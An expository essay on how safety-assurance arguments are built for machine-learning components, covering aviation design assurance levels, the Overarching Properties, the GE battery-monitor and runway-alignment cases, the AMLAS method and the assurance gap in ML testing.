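# Assurance arguments for machine-learning components and their premises about operating conditions

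## What an assurance argument for a learned component contains

An assurance argument is a written set of reasons for accepting a claim about a system, usually that it is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write such arguments for railways, nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft, where nobody can wait for an accident record before deciding. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a large formula with numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which the designer fixes before use, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in service. The aviation work deals mainly with learned AI, because a fixed network remains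 the same one the argument was written about.

There are two traditions for convincing a regulator that a system is safe. In the prescriptive tradition, a standard lists what a developer must do, and the developer shows that they did it. Airborne software has mostly followed this tradition, under a standard called DO-178C. The other tradition, strongest in Britain, requires the developer to explain why the system is safe. The British defence ministry's safety standard calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given environment. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began asking makers of infusion pumps for safety cases too. The regulator is the most important reader because it decides whether to approve the system, but customers, safety engineers and the developers themselves also read these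 documents. Aviation has always relied on arguments, as Wasson and Holloway (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, but for most of its history it left them implicit in the standards.

### The parts of an argument

In *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, Holloway (2023) treats an argument as an attempt to persuade an audience to accept a conclusion by reasoning from one or more premises. Most safety engineers call the conclusion the claim. Holloway defines a premise as a statement the writer thinks the audience believes. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a report that a team at GE wrote for the FAA, defines it more simply as a statement that is either true or false. The simpler definition suits safety work better, because a false premise can still lead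 to harm when the regulator believes it.

Evidence supports the premises of an assurance argument. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count observations, measurements and experiments on the system, its development or its environment as evidence. For example, a test log is evidence for the premise that the network stayed within its tolerance on every test image. If no evidence directly supports a premise, that premise becomes the claim of a smaller argument with its own premises, so real arguments form hierarchies.

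Context defines the terms and sets the scope of the claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but doesn't support, perhaps because another team will verify it. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, a premise, or the step from premises to claim. An argument and its evidence form an assurance case, although Wasson and Holloway avoid that term because people use it inconsistently for various larger packages.

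### One argument in two notations

Suppose a camera on an aircraft looks down the runway after touchdown, and a network turns each image into two numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the later of the GE team's two reports, use a hypothetical system of this kind. A simple argument about such a network, with invented tolerances and far thinner than anything a regulator would accept, looks like this in the Friendly Argument Notation:

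```
Believing
    <The network> gives the aircraft's position to within
    <tolerance> in all <operating conditions>
is justified by applying
    Results on a representative sample carry over to
    whatever the sample represents
to these premises
    The test images represent <operating conditions> {P1}
    <The network> stayed within <tolerance> on every
    test image {P2}
    The people who trained <the network> never had
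    the test images {P3}
    The software on the aircraft computes what
    <the network> computed under test {P4}
with these bindings
    <the network> : the trained model, weights fixed,
    as delivered for approval
    <tolerance> : 1 metre sideways, 2 degrees of heading
    <operating conditions> : the conditions on the
    operator's written list
unless
    Real camera images differ from simulated ones in a
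    way that changes the outputs {D1}
```

This notation handles context through bindings, which tie each marked term to something in the world. The "unless" block contains the defeaters. D1 is a real concern here because the images that Paul and colleagues describe came from a flight simulator, in which a model of one light aircraft rolled along one runway. An engineer could answer D1 by comparing the simulated images with real footage, or could narrow the claim.

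In the 2023 version of the notation, Holloway lets a writer choose between "is justified by" and "is required by". "Is required by" is for deductive arguments, such as the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. The runway argument can use only "is justified by", because all four premises could be true and the claim still false. For example, a sample can match the conditions well overall and contain no image of low sun on wet concrete. To write "is required by", the engineer would have to strengthen P1 and P2 until the tests included every image the camera could produce in service, and nobody knows how to support premises that strong.

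Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s, presents the same content as a diagram. A rectangle at the top, the goal, holds the claim. An arrow runs down to a parallelogram, the strategy, which holds the reasoning about representative samples. Four rectangles below it hold P1 to P4. A circle under each identifies the evidence, such as the test log for P2 or the access records of the image store for P3. Rounded boxes at the side hold the context, which here is the tolerance and the list of conditions. An oval marked with the letter A would hold an assumption, such as that the camera unit prepares images in flight exactly as it did for the tests. GSN's core symbols do not include one for D1.

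In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle with a diamond beneath it marks a goal that nobody has yet supported. When Paul and colleagues redrew their 2023 arguments in this form, they coloured such goals red to show where evidence was missing. Diagrams make gaps in a large hierarchy easier to find, although the wording of each premise is easier to attack in text. Neither format guarantees honest thinking. Charles Haddon-Cave, whose 2009 review examined the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, complained of GSN charts yards long that had become an end in themselves. He also warned that a top goal reading "acceptably safe" can push the people working on the goals below it towards a conclusion they have already assumed.

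### Component, data and conditions

The claim above is about the network, which is only one part of the aircraft. In the 2026 scheme of Paul and colleagues, the component up for approval is the network plus an input filter that blocks images unlike those the network learned from. The wider system also includes a camera unit that crops and shrinks the picture beforehand, a flight management system that decides on a steering correction, and an autopilot that carries it out. Even with an accurate network, the landing can be unsafe if the autopilot reacts too slowly, and occasional network errors may be tolerable if something downstream catches them. Paul and colleagues therefore argue only about the component as this system uses it, and leave the conventional parts to existing standards. Their argument rests on a set of assumptions. One is that images are prepared identically in development,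 in the approval tests and in flight. Otherwise, properties that engineers verified on the ground may not hold in the air.

P3 depends on keeping two bodies of data separate. Development data are everything the builders use to train, tune and check the model. Qualification data are for verifying the finished component, and the builders should not see them. Paul and colleagues argue that builders who know the qualification data may produce a model that does well only on those data, and that verifiers who have seen the development data may be biased towards passing or failing the component. The "test set" held back in machine-learning practice is usually not qualification data, though it is easily mistaken for it. The runway dataset, for example, has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, but the model's makers used the test images to help evaluate their designs, so by these definitions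 the test images are development data too.

People use "operating conditions" to mean either foreseeable operating conditions or an operational design domain (ODD). *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (Holloway, 2022) defines foreseeable operating conditions as the circumstances of use, both outside and inside the system, including every known normal and abnormal condition. An ODD is the written description of the conditions in which a system or component is designed to work. Designers choose an ODD, but the foreseeable conditions depend partly on weather and worn hardware. Suppose the ODD for the runway network excludes heavy rain. If a downpour can still begin while the aircraft is rolling, heavy rain remains foreseeable, and the argument needs a premise about what happens then. A smeared lens or a failing sensor belongs on the list of foreseeable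 conditions for the same reason. Paul and colleagues propose that customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulators agree on this list, each at their own level of detail.

### Why code-based assurance does not carry over

Conventional software assurance works by refinement. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes the process for civil aircraft. Engineers turn requirements into a specification that defines the required output for each input, then turn the specification into program logic, showing at each step that every piece traces back to a requirement. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly those tests cover the code. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage. For example, a line of code might permit steering if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is above 40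 knots. The tests must make the whole decision come out both true and false, do the same for each condition, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each one false in turn. If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

Neither half of this method works well for a trained network. The first problem is traceability. The runway network is tiny by current standards. It passes 128 pixel values through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to two outputs, and has roughly 2,300 adjustable numbers. Even so, no group of those numbers is "the part that handles shadows", so an engineer cannot attach a requirement about shadows to any part of the network. According to the FAA, the general difficulty is that conventional techniques assume a designer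 can explain every aspect of the design.

Code coverage is even less useful as evidence, because the code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds, and a handful of images will exercise nearly all of it. Replacing the trained weights with random ones makes the outputs useless but leaves line coverage unchanged. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe judges that such coverage is neither difficult to achieve nor very meaningful. In a research plan on certifying AI, the FAA likewise called reliance on low-level traceability and repeatable testing inappropriate or infeasible for many AI technologies.

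A network learns its behaviour from data, so the assurance argument has to cover that data. As Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". Paul and colleagues wrote in 2023 that development data are "roughly analogous" to low-level requirements, the most detailed layer of instructions from which a programmer writes code. In their 2026 report, the system requirement is an ordinary one, to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline. The high-level requirement gives that task to the network whenever it receives a filtered image. The low-level requirement is that the training data must include every known non-adversarial variation in the input that can affect the output under the foreseeable operating conditions.

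Training examples correspond only roughly to low-level requirements, because a requirement covers a whole range of inputs, while an example gives the right answer for one image. The training procedure determines how the network responds to images between the examples, and no document records how. A reviewer who has looked at all 179,327 training images still does not know what the network will do with a new one, whereas reading every requirement for a conventional program is enough to know what it should do next.

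Some learned components avoid this misfit. Goodloe notes that engineers already know how to build collision-avoidance logic by conventional means, so a usable specification already exists for a network that replaces it. Perception is harder to specify because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a runway.

### Design assurance levels

The amount of evidence needed depends on the effects a failure would have. Aviation grades this requirement using design assurance levels (DALs). A safety assessment identifies failure conditions, meaning behaviours that can contribute to a harmful effect on the aircraft or the people in it, and classifies them by severity, which determines the DAL.

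| Level | Class of failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, or a pilot killed or incapacitated, normally with loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins or in the crew's ability to cope |
| C | Major | Significant reduction in safety margins |
| D | Minor | Slight effect, well within the crew's abilities |
| E | No safety effect | No change in capability or crew workload |

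A component's level depends on how it is used rather than on its technology. The networks in the 2023 GE report are at level D. They estimate the charge and health of a battery that keeps the flight recorder running when the main supply fails. The runway network is at level A because wrong steering at landing speed can destroy the aircraft.

The level also determines which premises an argument must contain. Conventional level D software needs no review of its low-level requirements. Paul and colleagues applied that rule to the battery networks by analogy, and so left out the premises that the training data contain no malicious samples and that the engineers trained the model on the intended set. This rough analogy is weak support for leaving out both premises, and the omission would not be acceptable at level A.

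At the top level, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life is some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a tolerable rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. Reaching 10⁹ hours takes around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Conventional avionics meet the target because engineers understand the design almost completely before testing begins, so testing needs to supply much less of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the network as little as possible and surround it with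 simpler guards that engineers can understand. They concede that a guard that must perceive the runway may need a network of its own.

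## Intent, correctness and innocuity: premises for a neural network

A design assurance level tells an engineer how strong the evidence must be, but not which premises the evidence has to support. The Overarching Properties are one proposal for choosing those premises. There are three of them, and the idea is that a regulator can approve any product that has all three, whatever technology it uses. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the official statements, which amount to this:

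- Intent means that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness means that, under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including whatever the regulations and the safety assessment demand. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of it, which most engineers would call the requirements. The group that drafted the properties avoided that word because people tend to ignore a definition when they think they already know the term (Daw and Holloway, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, 2025). The implementation is the item submitted for approval. An impact is unacceptable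 if it compromises the safety assessment.

A cockpit light is meant to warn of low oil pressure. If the engineers specified the wrong threshold, the light lacks intent. If it stays off when the pressure falls below the specified threshold, it lacks correctness. If its wiring disturbs the compass, it lacks innocuity, even when the warning works.

Holloway explains the logic with an imaginary oracle called Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn says that a product has the three properties, a regulator can approve it without knowing who built it or how. Without an oracle, a regulator who approves a product has to believe that the three properties together are enough and that the product has them. The first belief is an assumption, and Holloway acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated it conclusively. Engineers have to argue for the second with every new product.

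Both beliefs also depend on the safety assessment, which helps define the desired behaviour and determines which impacts are unacceptable. The assessment must exist before anyone can claim the properties, but the properties do not cover how well the engineers carry it out. If it overlooks a hazard, a product could appear to have all three properties and still be dangerous.

### Origin and present standing

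The properties originated in a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015, with participants it had chosen from industry and government. They set out to condense the many objectives in existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems into a handful. When they presented the result in Texas in September 2016, reactions ranged from fury to enthusiasm. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria that reviewers could use to check a product, or its developer's processes, for the properties. Case studies in a European research project then revealed deficiencies in both kinds of criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments instead. It finished the text of the properties in April 2019.

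*Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (Daw, Beecher and colleagues, 2021) reported a hope that the FAA would eventually issue an Advisory Circular offering the properties as a means of compliance, an accepted way to satisfy a regulation. The FAA (2022) scheduled a first report on using the properties in novel examples, with training material, for September 2022. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues still described the properties as a foundation that the FAA and NASA were considering for a means of compliance.

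*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are, by construction, too abstract to be a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. Daw and Holloway reply that this abstraction lets the properties fit technologies that current standards do not cover. They list about a dozen case studies, from geofencing for drones to code generators. Five concern learned components, and three of those come from *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025), by Späth, Varchev and colleagues. Daw and Holloway do not report that any of the five led to an approval. The white paper's objection still holds, because someone has to write the premises that connect the properties to the evidence.

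The GE team wrote such a layer for neural networks in 2023. Paul and colleagues adopted a hybrid approach from Daw and colleagues, in which existing standards cover the conventional parts of a system and the properties cover only the parts that the standards do not suit. The applicant submits a planned argument early in the project. The regulator responds with rebuttals, and they continue the exchange until they agree. At the end, the applicant submits the completed argument with its evidence. The regulator has more to do than under DO-178C because it must also judge the reasoning, which experts have already accepted in the case of a standard.

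### The battery monitor

The GE team's test case, the backup supply for a flight recorder, must provide power for ten minutes, plus or minus one. Its battery health monitor uses two neural networks. One estimates the state of charge, which is the fraction of the charge stored at the start of the present discharge that remains. The other estimates the state of health, which is how much charge the battery can hold compared with a new one. The monitor triggers a recharge when the state of charge falls to 30 per cent, and signals that the battery needs replacing when the state of health falls below 70 per cent.

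The reason for using networks was commercial, since better estimates should mean fewer unnecessary charging cycles and longer gaps between maintenance visits. A bad estimate could leave the recorder without backup power, but the safety assessment classed that failure as minor, which put the monitor at level D. Paul and colleagues chose the case partly for its low stakes. They also wanted data from a traceable source and a network simple enough for formal analysis.

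The state of charge at time *t* has a simple definition:

```
SoC(t) = Q(t) / Qn
```

Here Qn is the battery's charge at the start of the discharge and Q(t) is the charge remaining at time t. The team calculated the correct answers for training by adding up the measured current over time. For example, a battery that starts with 2 ampere-hours and delivers 2 amperes for half an hour has lost 1 ampere-hour, so its state of charge is 50 per cent.

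The network estimates this figure from the voltage and current at the battery, the voltage and current at the load, and the temperature. It takes five past readings of each, two time steps apart, for a total of 25 inputs. The data came from a NASA laboratory that had charged and discharged four lithium-ion batteries until they lost 30 per cent of their capacity. The GE team trained the state-of-charge network on one battery and compared its estimates with the true values for the other three. They trained the state-of-health network, which had seven inputs, on three batteries and used the fourth for comparison.

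### The premises for intent

In 2023, Paul and colleagues wrote their premises for a generic component with a trained model and an input filter, which they called an input conditioner. The conditioner blocks off-nominal inputs, which are outside the range or kind the model was trained to handle. The component's written requirements serve as its defined intended behaviour.

Premise A1 is that the requirements correctly address every stakeholder constraint on the component. Without it, a network could pass all its tests and still do the wrong job. If someone had typed 3 per cent instead of 30 as the recharge threshold, a monitor that met the requirement exactly would let the battery run almost flat.

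Premise A2 is that there is a way to verify the requirements. The requirement allows the recharge command a tolerance of 3 percentage points, so a tester can tell when the monitor has failed, which would not be possible if it only required the monitor to estimate the charge "accurately".

A3 is the premise that the development data contain no malicious inputs. Paul and colleagues added it because good results on the qualification data do not guarantee safety. An attacker might plant training samples that teach the network to report a full battery whenever the temperature takes one rare value. If that value never occurs in the qualification data, the tests will not reveal this false report.

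A4 is the premise that the component will handle off-nominal inputs correctly. It is needed because development data can be sparse, and a model is prone to error where data is lacking.

A3 and A4 seem out of place under intent, since neither is about whether the written requirements match what people want. A3 belongs there only if one accepts the team's analogy between training data and low-level requirements, in which a poisoned sample is like a false requirement slipped into the specification. A4 fits more easily, because a specification that doesn't cover bad inputs is incomplete.

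### The premises for correctness

Officially, correctness concerns a component's behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions, but nobody can test a component under all of them. Paul and colleagues therefore argue instead that the component is correct under the qualification data, which are supposed to represent those conditions.

B1 is the premise that the engineers developed the model from the intended development data. The team calls it trivial, but A3 is of little use without it. An engineer could inspect one dataset for malicious samples, then mix up the files and train the model on another.

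B2 is the premise that the qualification data are an appropriate proxy for the foreseeable operating conditions. The substitution depends entirely on it. If B2 is false, the argument shows only that the component works on the data used to test it.

B3 and B4 together state that the component satisfies all the constraints in the requirements. Some of these constraints, such as the accuracy of an estimate, can be verified only with the qualification data, while others can be verified without it. B5 states that the finished component handles off-nominal inputs correctly. It is the counterpart of A4, which concerns what the requirements and design provide for. The numbering in the 2023 report is inconsistent because the general discussion uses the label B2 twice and so ends at B4, while the battery argument runs to B5.

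Paul and colleagues themselves write that B2 may be impossible to guarantee when continuous parameters define the operating conditions, because a finite set of samples always leaves values between them untested. The battery has several such parameters. The monitor must estimate the charge at any temperature from −15 to 55 °C and accept battery currents from 0 to 3 amperes.

The NASA data may not come close to covering those ranges. Paul and colleagues describe the batteries in one place as running at room temperature and discharging at a constant 2 amperes, and in another as running at different temperatures and loads. If the first description is right, a network trained on these data would have to extrapolate over most of the required range. Qualification data with the same limits would make B2 false much more plainly than the gaps between samples do. More batteries and a climate chamber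 could fix that problem but would still leave gaps between samples.

### The premises for innocuity

With conventional software, an engineer can look for code that no requirement calls for, then remove it or show that it is harmless. A trained network has no separate parts to examine in this way. Paul and colleagues therefore approached innocuity indirectly, with two premises:

- C1: the safety assessment identifies every failure mode of the component that could lead to an unacceptable impact.
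- C2: the requirements mitigate the effects of every failure mode identified.

The innocuity argument resembles a proof by contradiction. Suppose some part of the component could have an unacceptable impact. By C1, the safety assessment would list the failure mode responsible, and by C2, some requirement would mitigate it. If the component is correct, meaning that it satisfies its requirements, the impact cannot occur, so no such part exists. Correctness is therefore a third premise of the argument.

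The team called this an ad hoc solution because it had no principled way to identify a network's parts. The solution also proves more than the definition requires, since innocuity concerns only the parts of a product that nobody required, whereas C1 and C2 cover every harmful failure, including failures of the network's intended function. This makes C1 demanding. In a later note, Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have found every possible failure condition of a non-deterministic system in the real world.

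C1 and C2 led the team to look for failures specific to one software component, which conventional development at level D emphasizes less. As a result, the team wrote extra requirements around each network so that the monitor would not leave a decision to a network whose inputs lay outside the bounds of its training data.

### Evidence at level D

Paul and colleagues left out two premises, A3 and B1, at level D, by analogy with conventional software. For the others, they looked for evidence comparable to that expected at that level under DO-178C and aviation's system-development guidelines. They used the state-of-charge network as their example and treated it as a black box.

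| Premise | Content | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The requirements address every stakeholder constraint | A reviewer compares the requirements with the constraints |
| A2 | There is a way to verify the requirements | A reviewer reads the qualification plan |
| A3 | The development data contain no malicious inputs | None: dropped at level D |
| A4 | The component will deal correctly with off-nominal inputs | A reviewer looks for a mechanism in the requirements and design |
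| B1 | The engineers used the intended development data | None: dropped at level D |
| B2 | The qualification data represent the operating conditions | A reviewer examines the data |
| B3, B4 | The component satisfies all its requirements | Verification results, with qualification data where needed |
| B5 | The finished component handles off-nominal inputs correctly | Robustness tests with the qualification data |
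| C1 | The safety assessment identifies every harmful failure mode | A reviewer examines the assessment |
| C2 | The requirements mitigate every identified failure mode | A reviewer compares the requirements with the failure modes |

Most of the proposed evidence is one person's judgement of a document. This is normal at level D and may be reasonable for A1 or A2, where a competent reader can compare two lists. It is much weaker for B2, because the reviewer has to decide whether the data "adequately" represent the battery in service, and the proposal gives no measure of adequacy.

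A reviewer could accept A4 and still leave the network exposed to the inputs that worried the team, because the reviewer only has to confirm that a mechanism for off-nominal inputs exists. The monitor's requirements include one, since the monitor must report a failure if a voltage, current or temperature reading falls outside its permitted range. But the permitted range for the battery voltage is 0 to 40 volts, while the NASA laboratory charged its batteries to 4.2 volts. That check alone would pass readings nearly ten times higher than any in the training data.

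Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is provisional. They first say they believe the premises are necessary and sufficient, but later say that other combinations may also work and that they were sometimes conservative because they mainly wanted a sufficient set. If other combinations do work, not every premise on the list is necessary. They also want to stop relying on DO-178C to decide which premises apply at which level, and they call for further work to find inconsistencies or weaknesses in the arguments.

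### Whether innocuity depends on correctness

Published accounts of the battery case may be inconsistent. In the 2023 argument, innocuity requires correctness, and correctness requires B2. If nobody can guarantee B2, the argument establishes neither property. Yet Daw and Holloway report that for the state-of-health network, the data did not represent operation well enough to fully demonstrate intent and correctness, but innocuity was established. They attribute this result to the GE team's later work, including a 2024 paper, but do not explain how innocuity could hold alone.

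The official definitions do not make innocuity depend on correctness. The oil-pressure light, for example, could fail to come on and still disturb no other instrument. The GE team introduced the dependence because it could not separate the network into required and unrequired parts.

Even the GE argument does not require full correctness. C2 relies only on the requirements that mitigate a failure, and engineers can verify some of these without representative data. For example, whether the monitor reports a failure at 56 °C depends on a simple comparison that an engineer can test at its limits. If all the mitigations were like this, engineers could establish innocuity without proving the network's accuracy.

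Range checks will not catch a wrong estimate from ordinary readings, so something outside the network has to limit the damage. A timer that ordered a full recharge at fixed intervals, whatever the network estimated, would help, but it would lose some of the savings that justified the network. By 2026, Paul and colleagues had revised C2 to let requirements on downstream components provide the mitigation. To claim innocuity, engineers then had to show that those requirements existed and were sufficient. They could verify separately that the downstream components met them.

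The failure to show intent also suggests that the premises had changed before Daw and Holloway wrote. None of the 2023 premises for intent mentions representative data, so a shortage of such data could not have undermined intent, but the 2026 intent argument requires the development data to suit the foreseeable operating conditions. Daw and Holloway were therefore most likely describing a revised argument, in which innocuity no longer depended on full correctness.

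Even so, innocuity alone would not get the battery network approved, because the approach requires all three properties. Holloway's oracle adds that a product missing a property is not necessarily unsuitable, but that a regulator should not approve it without additional information.

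## Other ways to choose the premises: lifecycle patterns and individual systems

The Overarching Properties describe a finished product, so the GE team had to work back from them to premises about data and training. Researchers at the University of York start from the development work instead. Their method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers a learned component from its first requirements to its installation, and the developer makes an argument at every stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers before the system enters service.

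### AMLAS in six stages

Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks in curly brackets. The developer fills the blanks with the name of the component, its requirements and the documents that describe its surroundings. The six patterns link to form one safety case.

| Stage | What the developer argues | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in a described environment | Descriptions of system and environment, plus the other five stages |
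| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Checks against written data requirements |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the way of developing it suit the requirements | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development | Independent tests, and proofs where feasible |
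| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them on the real hardware, and someone manages any breach of the assumed conditions | Integration tests, monitoring |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car's camera-based stop-sign detector. They first set how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches a sign, so the detector can miss the sign in some of them. From this they derive three safety requirements. When a stop sign is on the planned path within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95 per cent of frames. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

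The 95 per cent figure is an example of how much can go wrong this early. A detector could reach it by missing an occasional frame of every sign, which is harmless, or by detecting nineteen signs in every frame and the twentieth in none, in which case the car would drive through one junction in twenty. The requirement needs to state that the rate applies to each sign separately.

Stage 2 turns the safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model. The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real signs the detector finds, the share of its detections that are correct, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. Paterson and colleagues require a score of at least 0.90. A detector that found 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms would meet this requirement, but it would miss twice as many signs as the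 first safety requirement allows.

They recognise that the threshold needs justifying, and the stage 2 pattern has a goal for this. However, the check they outline for distance seems to establish the converse of what safety requires. They propose to show that a box with too little overlap breaks the distance requirement, but they need to show that any box which breaks the distance requirement has too little overlap and so counts as an error.

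### What AMLAS requires of data

Paterson and colleagues set four criteria for data. Relevance is how well the data represent the operating environment and the system the model will be part of, so it corresponds to representativeness. Accuracy covers errors in measuring, processing and labelling. Balance means that the data include enough samples of each class of object. Completeness means that, for each class, the data include every feature that could disturb the model.

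The stop-sign example has six such features: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data requirement is to have samples of every viable one. In the example, too few of the collected images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

The example also shows how a developer might defend imperfect data. The images come from a different camera with comparable characteristics, and they were taken in Germany although the car will drive in Britain. The developers are to remove signs that British roads do not use. The data will still differ from British conditions because traffic in Germany keeps to the right, so a detector trained on it will have seen most signs on the right-hand side of the road, where British drivers rarely find them.

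AMLAS divides the data into development, internal test and verification sets. Developers train on the development set and use the internal test set to choose among candidate models. Both sets count as development data in the GE team's stricter sense. Only the verification set, which an independent group collects, corresponds to the GE team's qualification data.

Verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want the data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. The GE premise B2 instead requires the qualification data to represent the operating conditions as a whole. Difficult images are better at exposing weaknesses, but the results don't directly give the detector's failure rate in ordinary traffic. A set that represents ordinary traffic gives an estimate of that rate but may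 contain no half-hidden signs in fog.

### Premises that one method states and the other leaves out

AMLAS requires explicit support for several things that the three properties leave to the applicant, including the accuracy of the labels and the choice of model and training procedure. The developer must justify that choice in a log. The justification matters because tests are never fully conclusive, and a sensible development process is a further reason to believe their results. If Holloway's infallible oracle confirmed that the model met its requirements, nobody would need to know how the developers had chosen it.

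The move to the final hardware also has its own claim. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. The model in the car therefore differs slightly from the one that passed stage 5, and the developers must repeat the verification on the car's hardware. Correctness also covers this case, because it applies to the item submitted for approval, but an applicant who reads only the official wording could overlook the case.

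AMLAS, in turn, has no counterpart to innocuity. Its claims concern the component's safety requirements, so they cover unrequested behaviour only if a requirement forbids it. In the car that Paterson and colleagues describe, the detector feeds a database that holds a limited number of objects. A detector might find every stop sign and still report so many nonexistent lampposts that real objects drop out of the database. None of the three stop-sign requirements rules this out. AMLAS's four data criteria also include no equivalent of the GE premise about malicious training samples.

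The most important difference is that the GE team requires an applicant to support the premise (C1) that the safety assessment finds every harmful failure mode, whereas AMLAS, in its first pattern, assumes that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements. Such an assumption can fail. Paterson and colleagues report on an AMLAS safety case for software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Hazards that the designers had not identified emerged after the software reached clinical trials and clinical use. In one, the software correctly classifies a sample as cancerous but marks too little of the tissue on its map. This led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

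Other teams have applied AMLAS to automatic braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The first two stages were a significant challenge for the sepsis system because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what unsafe treatment was. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question. A developer can therefore satisfy all four without knowing how much each contributes to safety.

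### Assumptions, guarantees and the gap between them

For highly automated driving, Burton and colleagues proposed in 2017 to write the top claim as a contract. The contract has assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use it in this form:

```
For every input i:  if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds
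```

M(i) is the model's output for input i. A might be that the camera is clean and the car is on a motorway in daylight, and G that the model locates every hazardous object to within 20 centimetres. This form makes the limits of the developer's promise easy to see. If the lens is dirty, A is false and the contract guarantees nothing about the output.

No realistic model satisfies its guarantee on every input, so Burton and Herd weaken the claim to a probability:

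```
P( G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds ) ≥ AC
```

AC is the acceptance criterion, a success rate that someone has judged safe enough. The probability depends on how often each input occurs in use, and nobody knows this for city traffic. Developers can only measure the proportion of failures in a set of samples, which treats every sample as equally likely.

A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 images, 100 of which show fog. It fails on 10 of the foggy images and 9 of the others, a failure rate of 1.9 per cent. On a coast where 40 per cent of the driving is in fog, the same detector would fail on 4.6 per cent of images, even though every test result was correct.

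Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the assurance gap. They trace it to three sources: the complexity of the environment and the task, the limits of the data, and the complexity of the model. They then borrow a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to sort the resulting doubts by how far anyone can quantify them. For a pedestrian detector, the levels might look like this:

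- Level 1 is chance in the world itself, such as camera noise that makes two pictures of one scene differ.
- Level 2 is limited statistical confidence, such as the margin of error that remains after 10,000 test images.
- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete. The images may include nobody in a wheelchair.
- Level 4 is ignorance of how the relevant parts of the world fit together, so that nobody can list what the images ought to include.

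More testing of the same kind narrows the margin at level 2 but does not change levels 3 and 4. A developer who reports a failure rate with a tight confidence interval may therefore have addressed only the doubts that were easiest to quantify.

Burton and Herd look for remaining doubts in an argument's context, evidence and inferences. In their pedestrian example, the evidence that the range of inputs is well defined is in doubt because there is no complete definition of a pedestrian. This doubt then affects the context of other claims. The developers might add a check that rejects inputs unlike the training data, but to test it they need to know which inputs count as unlike, and that depends on the missing definition. So a premise about this check, meant to make up for incomplete data, can be uncertain for the same reason.

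Part of their remedy is to change the task. If the system must avoid every obstacle, human or not, the definition of a pedestrian matters less. Restricting where the vehicle may drive helps in a similar way. Both changes make the claim easier to support, and are probably more effective than adding evidence for a claim that nobody can state precisely.

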